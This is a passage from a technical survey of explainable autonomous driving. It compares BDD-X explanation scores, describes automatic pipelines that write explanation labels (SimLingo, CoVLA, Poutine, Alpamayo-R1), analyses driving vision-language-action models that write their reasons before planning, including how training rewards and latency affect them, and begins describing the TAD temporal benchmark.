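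| BEEF (2020) | 20 | not reported | 97.3 |
| ADAPT (2023) | 32 | 247.5 | 102.6 |
| DriveGPT4 (2023), filtered test set | 8 | 256.0 | 98.7 |
| RAG-Driver (2024) | 8 | 260.8 | 109.1 |

DriveGPT4's scores in the table come from its own paper. *RAG-Driver* lists different scores for it, 102.7 for justifications and 214.0 for descriptions. Because the papers differ this much on the same model, a lead of a few points is little evidence that one model is better than another.

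When two BDD-X annotators marked roughly the same interval, their justifications scored 97.49 against each other. The newer models seem to match an annotator's wording about as well as a second annotator does, though the comparison is rough because the models were scored on different clips. This doesn't mean that the models understand the scene as well as a person does, since a model can use the most common phrasing while each annotator has their own.

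### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newer BDD-X results don't form a single ranking, because the groups score different parts of the sentence and give their models different inputs. *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a CIDEr score for action descriptions 28.0% above the best earlier result, and smaller errors in speed and course, but claims no such gain for justifications. The system also retrieves similar clips and checks the proposed action against traffic rules written in logic, for example that a stop sign implies stopping or slowing down. These rules can correct the car's action and give a reason that someone can inspect, but the system uses them to verify the action, not to explain how the language model chose it.

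*Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (Mallick, Geiger and Kelava, 2026) reports a score of 105.9, apparently for the description and justification together, so the nearest comparison is DriveGPT4's 99.10 for the whole sentence, on a filtered test set. The work comes from a 2024 master's thesis and uses GPT-2, a small and old language model, so it doesn't show what current models can do. The score depends heavily on training with BDD-X sentences. Before that training, the same model scored 3.9. Video-LLaVA, a larger general-purpose model, reached at most 8.2 without it, even when the prompt prescribed the form of the sentence. RAG-Driver was built from a Video-LLaVA checkpoint.

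Some of this difference must be real knowledge of driving scenes, but much of it is probably style. Mallick and colleagues observed that their model at first produced the most frequent answers during training, as if choosing between two categories, and became more detailed only in the last few rounds.

*Multimodal Framework for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Zarghani, Ebrahimi and Malekesfandiari, 2025) reports the highest score, a BLEU-4 of 0.72 on BDD-X, compared with 0.114 for ADAPT's justifications. This score is not comparable with the rest because the model receives a text description of the scene as input, which it would not have on the road. The paper's example of such a description, "Slow down due to pedestrian crossing", already contains the reason for slowing down.

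### One clip, one action, one reason

All these models learned from clips that a person had already cut out. The annotator's start and end times indicate that something worth explaining happened, and when. A car on the road has no such markers, so Jin and colleagues had their real-time version of ADAPT repeatedly explain the last several seconds. On BDD-X, BEEF also receives the whole clip before it generates an explanation, so it can use frames recorded after the driver began to act.

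The sentences are also short. *X-Blocks* (2026) found an average of 13.8 words, including the description, across 16,392 BDD-X explanations, and calls this typical of driving instruction. The London instructor's real commentary was much richer, with plans and alternatives. Some models shorten the explanations further. Ben-Younes and colleagues dropped justifications of more than 20 words from the training data, and ADAPT limits each part to 15 word pieces. The annotator's full remark about the car with nowhere to park has 17 words because it also mentions a double-parked car ahead, so ADAPT could not reproduce all of it.

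Drivers' own explanations seem harder to imitate. On NARRATE, the best generator that Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues tested reached a BLEU-4 score of 0.036, about a third of ADAPT's score for justifications on BDD-X. That generator used labels and motion data rather than video, which accounts for an unknown part of the gap.

The models also explain each clip without information from earlier in the same drive. RAG-Driver receives information from outside the clip, but it comes from other people's drives. In one of the 34 explanations that Ben-Younes and colleagues checked, the annotator gave the previous manoeuvre as the reason ("since the car had just turned right"), while BEEF answered "because the road is clear".

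## Making explanation labels without annotators

Crowd workers wrote the sentences that Kim's model and its successors learned from, but no company could hire enough workers to explain everything its cars record. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to generate the training explanations with software. The software can take the reason for an action from the program that drives a simulated car, apply rules to objects tracked in a real recording, or ask a large model to propose a reason.

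One braking event shows how the results differ. A car is following a blue SUV towards a junction. The traffic light turns red and the SUV slows down. The driver brakes because the SUV is slowing, and three seconds later a pedestrian who was waiting at the kerb steps onto the crossing.

### Turning a simulator's state into sentences

In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a driving VLA in CARLA, a driving simulator. They collected about 3.1 million samples at four per second, or some 215 hours, by letting a rule-based program called PDM-lite drive the car. This "expert" program reads the positions and speeds of other road users directly from the simulator instead of detecting them in camera images.

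The expert chooses its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research. In its standard form, the formula sets the acceleration to

a × (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²).

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its current speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to whatever is ahead, and s* the gap the car should keep in the current situation. On an empty road s is very large, so the last term is close to zero and the car speeds up towards v₀. When an object is close ahead, s is small, so the last term dominates and the car brakes. A script can therefore look up which object set the speed.

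The script that Renz and colleagues wrote builds a commentary in four steps:

1. It describes the route. The default is "Follow the route", but a template such as "Go around the construction site" replaces it when the car has to leave its lane.
2. It compares the current speed with the expert's target speed and the speed limit, and adds a phrase such as "Slow down" or "Remain stopped".
3. It adds the reason, based on the object that set the speed. A vehicle gets a colour, a type and a rough position, and a traffic light gets its current colour.
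4. Just before a junction, it adds a remark about the other vehicles there.

For the braking event, the templates would give the correct reason: "Follow the route. Slow down to remain behind the blue SUV that is slowing down because of a red traffic light." If the pedestrian later becomes the object that sets the speed, the script switches to a sentence about the pedestrian from that frame on.

Renz and colleagues also used the rules from *DriveLM* to generate 28 million question-answer pairs about the scenes in 1 million frames. Because rules produce repetitive phrasing, they had GPT-4 write 20 alternative versions of each question and answer, which vary the wording without adding new reasons. The training program picks among these versions.

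The commentary accurately reports the expert's reasons, which human annotation of a recorded drive cannot guarantee. But the network trained on the commentary is a separate system that drives from camera images, so the expert's reasons may not explain the network's decisions.

The expert can also react to things that the camera doesn't show. When the car steers back into its lane after passing an obstacle, the front camera often no longer shows the obstacle, so Renz and colleagues use the label "Return to your original route after avoiding the obstacle." The simulator still has a record of what the obstacle was, such as a parked car with an open door, and a model with a longer memory could learn from a label that included this. Simulators are thus a promising source of explanations that link distant events, but only for the kinds of events that someone has programmed into them.

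### Rules applied to tracked objects

A real recording has no such state, so software has to estimate where everything was. *Temporal Object Captioning for Street Scene Videos from LiDAR Tracks* (Gopinathan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) starts with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. A detector finds the road users in each scan, and a tracker links the detections into paths over time.

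A program then divides the recording into segments in which the car keeps doing the same thing. It compares the car's speed and turning rate with fixed thresholds, and gives each moment one label for speed (accelerating, decelerating, cruising or stationary) and one for direction (left, right or straight). A new segment starts when either label changes. The program discards segments shorter than 8 frames or longer than 300.

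Within each segment, the program selects moving cars, trucks, bicycles and pedestrians from a rectangle in front of the car. For each one, it records the lane at every moment and whether the object is approaching, moving away, keeping its distance or standing still. Then it removes repetitions and writes one sentence for each state that remains. The 63 opening sentences and 78 follow-up sentences can form 4,914 two-sentence captions.

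For the SUV, the caption would be roughly "Host is approaching a car traveling on the host lane. It continues to be on the host lane but is now stationary." "Host" means the recording car. The caption describes how the scene changed but not why. It leaves out the traffic light, because the program tracks only road users, and it doesn't connect the SUV's slowing with the recording car's braking. A rule could insert "because" whenever the recording car brakes while the gap ahead is shrinking, but that would again be an observer's guess about why the driver braked.

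The segments also don't work well for long explanations. Each one ends when the car changes what it is doing, so no caption can connect an event in one segment with an action in the next.

Gopinathan and colleagues trained a video captioning model on about 50,000 clips with one-sentence captions. The model receives only camera images. Its captions had a BLEU-4 score of 0.70 against the rule-made captions on recordings from the same source, and 0.43 on nuScenes, a public dataset with a different camera setup. These scores show that a model can learn the templates, but not that its captions are correct, because the same rules produced the reference captions.

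### Asking a large model for the driver's reason

In the third approach, a large VLM acts as a teacher. It writes explanations for recorded driving, and a smaller model learns from them.

*CoVLA* (Arai, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) combines a teacher model with rules. Its dataset contains 10,000 thirty-second scenes from in and around Tokyo. Rules generate a caption for every frame from the car's motion, the vehicle ahead and any traffic lights a detector has found. VideoLLaMA 2, a VLM, then receives eight frames from a three-second window, along with the rule-based text to help keep it factual, and adds details the rules missed. The VLM wrote 100,000 captions in less than a day on eight GPUs. Combining these with the rule-based text for each frame produces 6 million captions, with 60 frames sharing each VLM caption.

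Arai's group prompted the VLM to identify potential risks, not to explain the driver's action. For the braking event, the caption would describe the car as going straight behind another car and decelerating, with a red light nearby. It might also include a warning to watch out for the pedestrian at the kerb. A reader would probably assume the car braked for the pedestrian, although the caption doesn't give that as the reason.

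The creators of *Poutine* found the CoVLA captions too uniform and generated new ones for the same recordings, as well as for a Waymo dataset of unusual situations. Their teacher is a version of Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters. It receives the driving command as well as three recent frames and the car's path, including the true next five seconds. The teacher then performs three tasks:

1. It goes through a list of object classes, such as pedestrians and traffic elements, and answers "yes" or "no" for whether one materially affects the car's future path.
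2. It explains how the objects marked "yes" influence the path.
3. It picks a speed change and a manoeuvre from fixed lists.

In early tests, yes-or-no questions gave much better labels than open-ended ones. Nobody checked the finished labels. Generating all 240,500 captions took twelve GPUs one day. At that rate, the same machines would need about 112 days to write the 27 million explanations required to cover Alpamayo-R1's pool of recordings as densely as BDD-X. The computing time needed to write labels is no longer a serious obstacle, but it is harder to establish whether the reasons they give are right.

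For the braking event, this teacher might write, "The car slows down because the SUV ahead is braking for the red light and a pedestrian is waiting to cross." A passenger would probably like this sentence best of those so far, but the pedestrian played no part in the driver's decision, and the teacher couldn't determine that from the recording.

In *Impromptu VLA*, Chi, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the same 72-billion-parameter model to label about 80,000 clips of difficult situations, such as roadworks and roads with unclear edges. To get an explanation, they gave the model an image, the car's speed, the navigation command and the driver's decision for the next three seconds, and asked for "the most likely reason for this decision". They were asking the model to rationalize the decision, and some of the printed answers accordingly contain the phrase "is likely due to".

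### The hindsight problem

A teacher given only the past has to predict what the driver will do. Half a second before the driver brakes for the SUV, it might predict that the car will continue at the same speed. The text would then describe steady driving while the recorded path slowed down, and a model trained on such pairs would learn that text and path don't have to match. *Poutine* therefore gives the teacher the recorded future path, and reports that this made the captions much more consistent with the path, but doesn't quantify the improvement.

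The drawback is that the teacher is now given the outcome of the decision it explains. The possible errors depend on whether it receives future images or only the future path.

If the teacher receives the whole clip of the braking event, it may explain the braking by something that happened later. For example, it may write that the car slowed because a pedestrian was crossing, although the pedestrian stepped out three seconds after the driver braked. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, calls this "causal confusion" and lists it among the common faults of existing datasets. A model that learns from such a label is trained to name a crossing pedestrian when its input shows someone standing still. The BDD-X workers had the same problem because they could skip forward in the video.

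CoVLA may have a mild form of this problem. It uses the same VLM output for every frame in a three-second window, so the text for an early frame may describe something that appears up to three seconds later.

*Poutine* avoids this, because its teacher gets no images from the future. But a future path alone can still lead to a wrong reason. Suppose a driver slows down on a quiet street to turn into their own driveway, while a cyclist is on the far side. The teacher gets the path, which shows the car slowing down, and three camera views, which show the cyclist. It produces the explanation "Slowing down for the cyclist", which matches the path but isn't why the driver slowed down. Removing all information from the future wouldn't prevent this mistake, since the cyclist was visible the whole time.

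Results from Arai and colleagues suggest that labels can contain information about the car's motion that the model learning from them doesn't receive as input. Their driving model predicts a three-second path from one image, the car's speed and a caption. Its average displacement error was 0.955 metres with captions it generated itself, the only kind available on the road, and 0.814 metres with the dataset's captions, which draw on the car's measured motion. The errors were largest when the two captions disagreed about words such as "deceleration" and "left". The researchers attribute the weaker result mainly to the difficulty of inferring a driver's intention from a single frame.

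Even simulator labels can depend on the future. The script for SimLingo uses "Wait for a gap in the traffic before changing lanes" only if the car stays stopped for the next two seconds. This is less of a problem in a simulator, because the script doesn't have to infer the expert's reason from the outcome.

### Separating past from future in the Alpamayo-R1 labels

The labelling method in *Alpamayo-R1* is meant to use knowledge of the driver's action without letting later events into the reason given for it. NVIDIA calls the resulting explanations a Chain of Causation. The dataset has 700,000 video segments, most of them apparently labelled by machine. NVIDIA used it to train a driving VLA that writes its reasons before it plans a path.

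To find decisions worth explaining, the method first uses rules to select twenty-second clips in which the driver reacted to something, for example by stopping for a light, or prepared for a manoeuvre, for example by waiting for room to change lanes. Within a clip, the "keyframe" marks the moment of decision. For a reaction, this is usually half a second before the car's behaviour changes. The two seconds before the keyframe count as history and the six seconds after it as future.

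Human labellers work in two stages:

1. They watch only the two seconds of history and note what could influence the decision, such as traffic lights, other road users or the planned route.
2. They watch the future as well, and choose at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a list of fifteen. They then write an explanation that uses only causes noted in the first stage, plus the route or traffic signals where relevant.

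For the automatic labels, rules find the keyframes by detecting changes in the car's motion, such as from "maintain speed" to "gentle decelerate". A large model such as GPT-5 then receives the video at two frames per second, along with the car's path and motion. The prompt instructs the model to take causes only from the history and to use the future only to identify the decision. The model ranks the causes and keeps those that directly influenced the decision. The tool for human labellers enforces the separation of past and future, but the automatic version seems to rely largely on the model following its instructions.

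For the braking event, the method should produce something like "Slow down to keep a safe distance from the SUV ahead, which is braking." It should leave out the pedestrian, who steps onto the crossing too late to count as a cause. It should also leave out the traffic light, because the quality rules favor the most immediate cause. The rules include a nearly identical example, in which the stopped vehicle ahead is a better reason than the red light when the car isn't first in the queue.

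That rule makes short explanations more precise but longer ones less useful. A passenger who asks why the car has been stopped for a minute wants to hear about the light, or about the accident beyond it. The two-second history has the same drawback. It was meant to cover everything the driver needed to know, but it leaves out a speed limit sign passed three minutes earlier and a "lane closed ahead" sign passed ten seconds earlier. Under the checklist, labellers mark a decision as "unobserved" if they find no cause in the history. This label is more useful than an invented reason because it shows where a longer history is needed.

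A second person checks every human label, and experienced auditors recheck 10 to 20% of them. *Alpamayo-R1* describes automatic labels as sufficient for large-scale training, but human-verified data, roughly 10% of the total, as essential for further training and for evaluation. That would be about 70,000 of the 700,000 segments.

### Where people are still involved

"Without human annotation" can reasonably mean that no person wrote, chose or corrected the explanation of any particular clip. The SimLingo commentary, the LiDAR captions, CoVLA and the *Poutine* labels meet this definition. Alpamayo-R1's dataset meets it only in part. Impromptu VLA doesn't meet it, because annotators accepted, rejected or lightly edited every label.

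Every pipeline still depends on people's earlier work. People chose the thresholds, wrote the templates and prompts, and decided which object classes the teacher could mark. Vehicle and traffic-light detectors usually learn from boxes people drew. VLM teachers learned from text written largely by people, so they tend to give the reasons people usually give. In recordings of real traffic, a human driver also took the action being explained.

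A model trained on human labels can also label a much larger dataset. In *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the action labels of the 104-hour Honda dataset and used it to label 1,747 hours of YouTube driving. A separate VLM described each frame on its own, so it couldn't report a traffic light changing. These labels describe actions and scenes but not the reasons for the actions.

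The annotation pipeline in *Strategic Fusion of Vision Language Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relies on human work, although the paper calls it automatic. A language model uses human descriptions of Honda clips, along with the car's motion and tracked objects, to write a scene description, a recommended manoeuvre and a reason. People then reviewed the results for all 1,000 clips.

| Pipeline | What people prepared | What people did to individual labels | Published check of label quality |
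|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | the expert's rules, scenarios and templates | nothing reported | none |
| LiDAR captions | thresholds and templates | nothing | none |
| CoVLA | caption rules and prompts | nothing reported | examples of errors, no rate |
| *Poutine* | prompt and object list | nothing | none |
| Impromptu VLA | scene categories and prompts | reviewed every label | scene categories only |
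| *Alpamayo-R1* | list of decisions, keyframe rules and prompts | wrote or verified a small share | comparison with human judgments |

### How often the labels are wrong

None of these pipelines comes with a simple error rate for the reasons it generates. Arai and colleagues report that CoVLA captions sometimes mention objects that aren't there, such as a wooden fence, or confuse left and right, but they don't report how often.

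Chi and colleagues compared their teacher model with experts on 200 images. Its F1 scores were 0.90 for temporary traffic rules, 0.81 for unusual moving obstacles and 0.91 for difficult road conditions. The F1 score combines the share of the model's findings that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The task was to sort scenes into categories, which is much easier than identifying a driver's reason.

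The human review didn't remove every error from that dataset either. In one printed example, the navigation command is to turn left and the plan is to keep speed and turn right, but the explanation is about why the car goes straight, and gives traffic cones and a digger as the likely reason. The recorded path is almost straight, moving less than a metre sideways over 27 metres. *Alpamayo-R1* reprints the example to illustrate faulty reasoning.

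*Alpamayo-R1* contains the most detailed check. GPT-5 answered true-or-false questions about whether the decision in each of 2,000 samples was right, whether the causes were present and whether they explained the decision. Its answers agreed with human judgments 92% of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form explanations. If the maximum score is 100%, the free-form explanations can't have scored above 43%. The paper doesn't give the structured labels' score, so their error rate is unknown.

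The comparison also favours the structured labels somewhat, because the questions cover exactly the elements that the structure requires. GPT-5 is also the paper's example of a labelling model, so labeller and judge may share blind spots, although the agreement with people makes a large distortion less likely. People who judge such a label are observers too, so they can notice that a traffic light is missing from the image, but not that the driver was braking for the driveway.

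*nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving situations, measures how far automatically proposed labels agree with experts before anyone corrects them. One expert then reviews each proposal, a second audits the result, and they remove cases that remain ambiguous. *nuReasoning* warns that this reduces the labelling model's biases but cannot eliminate them. A reviewer may well accept a proposed reason that sounds sensible, even if they would have written a different one from scratch.

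Driving models are also starting to produce training labels. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists an automatic pipeline for Chain of Causation labels as part of the company's open platform. NVIDIA has also released Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter driving VLA that it says produces structured labels along with paths and reasoning text. If developers use such a model to label data for its successor, the successor could learn the same errors, such as attributing braking to any visible pedestrian.

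## Models that write their reasons before they act

Kim's 2018 model computed the controls first and then generated a sentence explaining them, while ADAPT produced both in parallel. A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model writes its reasons first and then uses them as part of the input for planning a path, so the text can in principle change how the car drives. How much the text affects the driving depends on how engineers connect it to the path and what they reward during training.

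### How the text reaches the path

The language model inside a driving VLA produces one token at a time, each based on everything before it. The probability of a particular text and path for a given scene is therefore

p(text, path | scene) = p(text | scene) × p(path | text, scene).

The last factor includes both the text and the scene, so the path may depend on the text but doesn't have to. If the images, speed and route already determine where the car should go, the model can predict the path equally well whatever it has written.

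In the simplest design, the model writes both its reasons and its path as text. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that EMMA, a research model from Waymo, writes a four-part rationale before giving the positions of its path. EMMA uses Google's Gemini and outputs the path as text, according to *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Digits are slow to write, and language models handle them poorly. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compares a version of its model trained to write coordinates with one trained to write special path tokens. The tokens raised the driving score, which combines safety, progress and comfort, from 71.3 to 80.5 out of 100, and cut the average time per plan from 7.65 to 3.95 seconds.

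Each of AutoVLA's 2,048 path tokens represents half a second of movement as a shift forward, a shift sideways and a change of heading. The movements come from recorded traffic, so a real car can perform each of them. After its reasoning text, the model writes ten of these tokens, which make up a five-second path. The tokens can depend on the text, as any word depends on earlier words, but they can also depend directly on the images, the car's speed and the navigation instruction. Some training examples replace the reasons with a fixed phrase meaning that none are needed. They let the model respond quickly on easy roads, but they also teach it to plan without an explanation.

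The two Alpamayo models, R1 and 1.5, write a short explanation and leave the path to a separate generator. The generator doesn't receive the sentence as words. It receives the language model's cache, which holds the internal vectors computed for the images, the car's recent motion and the text. It then uses a method called flow matching. Let a be the human driver's next 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, and ε a random sequence of the same length. Training mixes the two,

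aₜ = t·a + (1 − t)·ε,

and teaches the generator to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the driver's controls. On the road, the generator starts from pure noise and moves in the predicted direction in five or ten small steps. A formula for vehicle motion converts the result into positions.

The cache also covers the images and the car's motion, so the generator can plan from those and give the text little weight. NVIDIA also stops the generator's errors from changing the language model during training, so the language model can't learn from them to write more useful text.

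ORION, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the carmaker Xiaomi, has the narrowest connection between written reasons and planning. Its language model answers questions about the scene, the important objects and the right action, then produces a single planning token. The planner receives only that token's internal vector and converts it into a probability distribution, which is trained to be close to a distribution computed from the recorded path. The vector may carry information from the answers, but it may equally carry information from the compressed images that the language model also received. In one of ORION's three training stages, the model learns to plan without the descriptive questions and answers. Zhou and colleagues group ORION with a 2024 LINGO model from the British company Wayve because both pass internal action tokens to another component.

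### Learning from examples, then from rewards

Training begins with imitation, in which the model receives a recorded scene and learns to reproduce a labelled explanation followed by the recorded path. A larger VLM that was told the driver's action wrote most of AutoVLA's labels, and human checkers accepted 88.8% of a sample of 3,000. Fewer examples came with reasons than without, so Zhou and colleagues gave those with reasons forty times the weight in the loss.

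Imitation training connects the text and the path only loosely. During training, the model predicts the path tokens after the labelled text, but on the road it predicts them after its own text. The loss compares the text and the path with their own labels, but not with each other. In a stop-sign example from *Alpamayo-R1*, the text correctly says that the car should stop and then accelerate, but the planned path stops halfway and never resumes.

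In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text and path and receives a score for them. AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 both use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each scene, the model produces a group of outputs, and each output i gets an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.

If three outputs receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their average is 0.7 and their advantages are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Training makes the first output more likely and the other two less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its imitation-trained version. AutoVLA also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

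AutoVLA's reward is a measure of driving quality minus a penalty for long reasoning. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasons are correct, so training favors writing them only where they improve the driving score by more than the penalty.

Alpamayo-R1's reward has separate parts for the text, the path and the agreement between them. A large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 against the labelled explanation. The path loses points for collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path. For agreement, a program converts the path into simple motions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. The agreement reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't interpret the text.

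*Alpamayo-R1* reports what happened as NVIDIA added these rewards to a small version of the model:

| Training | ADE (m) | Text grade (0–5) | Text–path agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reward for text | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reward for agreement | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reward for safety | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

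When training rewarded only the explanations, their grade rose by almost half, but the path matched them less often than before. A developer who looked only at the explanations would have seen a clear improvement and missed the drop in agreement. Adding a reward for agreement between the explanation and the path fixed that drop and also brought the path closer to the human driver's.

However, the agreement reward covers only the action described, not the reason given for it. Suppose the car brakes because the SUV ahead is braking, but the model writes "Slow down because a pedestrian is waiting." The text and the path both have the car slowing down, so the reward is 1. The text grade might catch the wrong cause, but it relies on a label about the human driver, not the model. A high agreement score also doesn't show whether the text influenced the path or only predicted it.

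It is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed to Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, say that the R1 model they tested had only imitation training and that 1.5 differs from it only by reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues say that 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. If they are right, comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. ORION had no reinforcement learning. Its three training stages taught it to answer questions, then to plan, and then to do both.

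### Driving with and without reasons

*Alpamayo-R1* offers the most informative comparison because it separates the action description from the justification. NVIDIA trained one version of the model to output only a path, another to list simple motions before the path, and a third to write a full explanation first. Each version made six predictions per scene and was scored on the ADE of the best one.

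On difficult scenes, the error was 0.994 metres for the path-only version, 0.928 with the list of motions and 0.868 with the full explanation. About half of the improvement came from listing the motions and the rest from adding the reasons. On more ordinary scenes, the error fell only from 0.834 to 0.794 metres, and listing the motions accounted for about a third of the drop. When the same small model had no route information, listing the motions made its paths slightly worse, but full explanations still helped a little.

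NVIDIA also tested the models in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. The model with explanations left the drivable area in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the path-only model. Its rate of close encounters was 3% instead of 4%, which the paper reports as a 25% reduction. That difference is less than one scenario out of 75, and each figure has an uncertainty of two to three percentage points. The distance driven between incidents that were the car's own fault was nearly the same for both models.

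Fu and colleagues found a larger effect for ORION in the CARLA simulator. It completed 54.6% of 220 short routes when trained on question answering as well as planning, compared with 44.7% when trained on planning alone. Its open-loop error, measured against recorded paths, was 0.68 metres in both cases, so that measure alone would not have shown the benefit.

On one of AutoVLA's two test datasets, models trained with reasons did no better than models trained only on paths when there were fewer than 50,000 training examples, but did better when there were more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that structured reasoning is harder to learn from limited data.

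These experiments compare models with different training, so they don't show whether a model drives better when it writes out its reasons while driving. A model could learn from explanations which objects matter and then plan just as well without writing anything. Manalu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Song and colleagues that supports this possibility. In that study, planning could remain strong without generated reasoning, but got worse without the written information in the prompt.

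### The time it takes to write

AutoVLA takes 1.07 seconds on average to plan without writing reasons and 10.5 seconds when it writes them. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 15 metres in the shorter time and 146 metres in the longer, so reasoning this slow can't guide it through a changing scene.

Alpamayo-R1 is far quicker. On a powerful NVIDIA graphics card, it plans in 29 milliseconds without text and 99 milliseconds with it, just within the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA gives as the usual limit for real-time driving. Writing the 40 tokens of text takes the extra 70 milliseconds. The separate generator produces the path in less than 9 milliseconds, whereas writing it token by token would take 222.

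Much of the time difference between the models comes from the length of the text. AutoVLA learned from explanations of up to 700 tokens, which included a scene description, the important objects and the likely intentions of other road users. At Alpamayo-R1's writing speed, 700 tokens would take about 1.2 seconds, so hardware and software must also account for a good part of the difference.

Reinforcement learning cut AutoVLA's average time from 3.95 to 1.31 seconds, partly by leaving out reasoning in simple scenes, and raised its driving score by 10.6%. If the modes with and without full reasoning each stayed as fast as before, the share of scenes with full reasoning would have fallen from about 30% to about 3%. Faster reactions suit passengers, but an investigator would find no written reason for most decisions.

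The model in *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) always writes an explanation of about 100 words and still plans in 1.57 seconds. *AutoMoT* (2026) runs reasoning and path generation at different rates within one model. The car can then update its path without waiting for new text, but the latest explanation may describe a scene that has already changed. The model in *Counterfactual VLA* checks its planned motions and revises them before the car moves. An engineer could use the resulting text to see which plan the model rejected.

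These models have had limited testing on real roads. Zhou's and Fu's groups tested theirs on recordings and in simulation, and Fu and colleagues say their model's computing demands limit its use in real time. NVIDIA put Alpamayo-R1 in a test vehicle, which drove through city traffic without human intervention. In the published example, the car stops for a red light, waits, and turns once the light is green, while the model writes its reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* gives no distance or number of trips for these tests, and doesn't report whether anyone in the car could read the text. The tests show that the model can run in a car, but not whether any commercial service shows its explanations to passengers.

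### Reasoning without words

Some developers have tried to avoid the overhead of written reasoning by moving the intermediate steps out of language. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, an NVIDIA survey of 130 methods by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), finds that language-based methods are still the most common. The alternatives include predicted images of the next few seconds, maps of which space will be occupied, and internal vectors that people can't read.

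Speed is only one motive. Tang and colleagues point out that the words "rubbish bin" and "stalled car" have very different meanings, although a driver avoids both objects in the same way. Language also describes distances and angles imprecisely. "A pedestrian is near the crossing" may be true whether the person is half a metre or three metres from the kerb, but the planner needs the actual distance.

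OneVL, one of the models in the survey, replaces written reasoning with six internal positions, four for visual information and two for language. It scored 88.84 on a driving test and took 4.46 seconds, while a version with written reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds. On this test, omitting the written reasoning saved about a third of the time and left the score practically unchanged.

People can check written reasons more easily than internal vectors or predicted images. When a model writes that the light is red, a passenger can look at the light, and an engineer can search thousands of drives for explanations that mention lights that weren't there. An engineer can also change the sentence and see whether the path changes. Doing this with internal vectors requires another tool to translate them, and the translation may be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. A predicted image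 is easier to inspect than a vector, but it shows what the model expects to happen, not which part of the scene made it brake.

The effect of removing a model's written reasoning depends on whether that reasoning shaped the car's path. Tang and colleagues warn that the text can be a rationalization if a separate planner produced the action, in which case removing it takes away some reassurance but little information. If the path does follow from the text, people who aren't specialists lose one of the few parts of the system they can examine.

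### A few seconds per explanation

All these models plan from very little history. AutoVLA receives four frames spanning 1.5 seconds from each of three cameras and plans five seconds ahead. Alpamayo-R1 receives two seconds of driving and plans about six seconds ahead. The model in *Devil is in Narrow Policy* receives one current image and 1.5 seconds of the car's motion, and plans four seconds ahead. Their explanations can link something visible now, or a moment ago, to a manoeuvre about to begin.

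Alpamayo-R1 writes a new explanation for every input. At ten explanations a second, a half-hour drive would produce 18,000, and none would describe the drive as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues also observed Alpamayo's text switching between conflicting decisions, such as turning left and turning right, from one step to the next. Each explanation might make sense on its own, but a passenger who read them in order would not know what the car was going to do.

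ORION has a somewhat longer memory. It stores compressed information from 16 earlier frames, which would span about 8 seconds at two frames a second. Its training includes questions about the past, such as whether a traffic light has affected the car's driving in the last few frames. Adding the memory and these questions raised the share of completed routes from 49.8% to 54.6%.

Storing more per frame didn't always help. In a simplified version of the experiment, ORION's driving score rose from 65.1 without history vectors to 74.1 with 16, then fell to 62.5 with 32. Fu and colleagues think the extra history reduces the model's focus on the current frame, which matters more for driving. Explaining the last few minutes of a drive would still require more history.

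## Checking whether a model can follow events over time

A longer memory helps a model explain its decisions only if the model can work out what happened during the period that memory covers. To explain a stop caused by an earlier detour, for example, it has to recognise the detour and know that it came before the stop and roughly how long it took. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) defines this temporal understanding as recovering when an event occurs, how long it lasts, and how evidence from different moments fits together. Researchers can test it without a written explanation of the drive, because they can check the answer to a question like "did the car turn before it stopped?" against the recording.

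### Seven kinds of question in TAD

*From Segments to Scenes* (Cannons, Alvar and colleagues, 2026) introduced TAD (Temporal Understanding in Autonomous Driving), a benchmark of 5,861 questions about 150 videos from the nuScenes dataset, each about 20 seconds long. The researchers divided each video into ten overlapping five-second segments. Annotators labelled what vehicles were doing in each segment, choosing from eight actions such as "starting", "turning left" and "changing lanes to the right". They also had an overhead view of each vehicle's path, which the models don't receive. A program used the labels to fill in seven question templates, and people checked the results.

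The labels describe each action from the point of view of the vehicle performing it. If an oncoming truck turns right, the correct answer is "turn right", even though the truck moves to the left in the camera image.

| Task (number of questions) | Example | People | Chance | InternVL3-38B | Gemini-2.5-Flash | RoboTron-Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the action (2,604) | What is the bus doing in this segment? | 82 | 12 | 51 | 53 | 44 |
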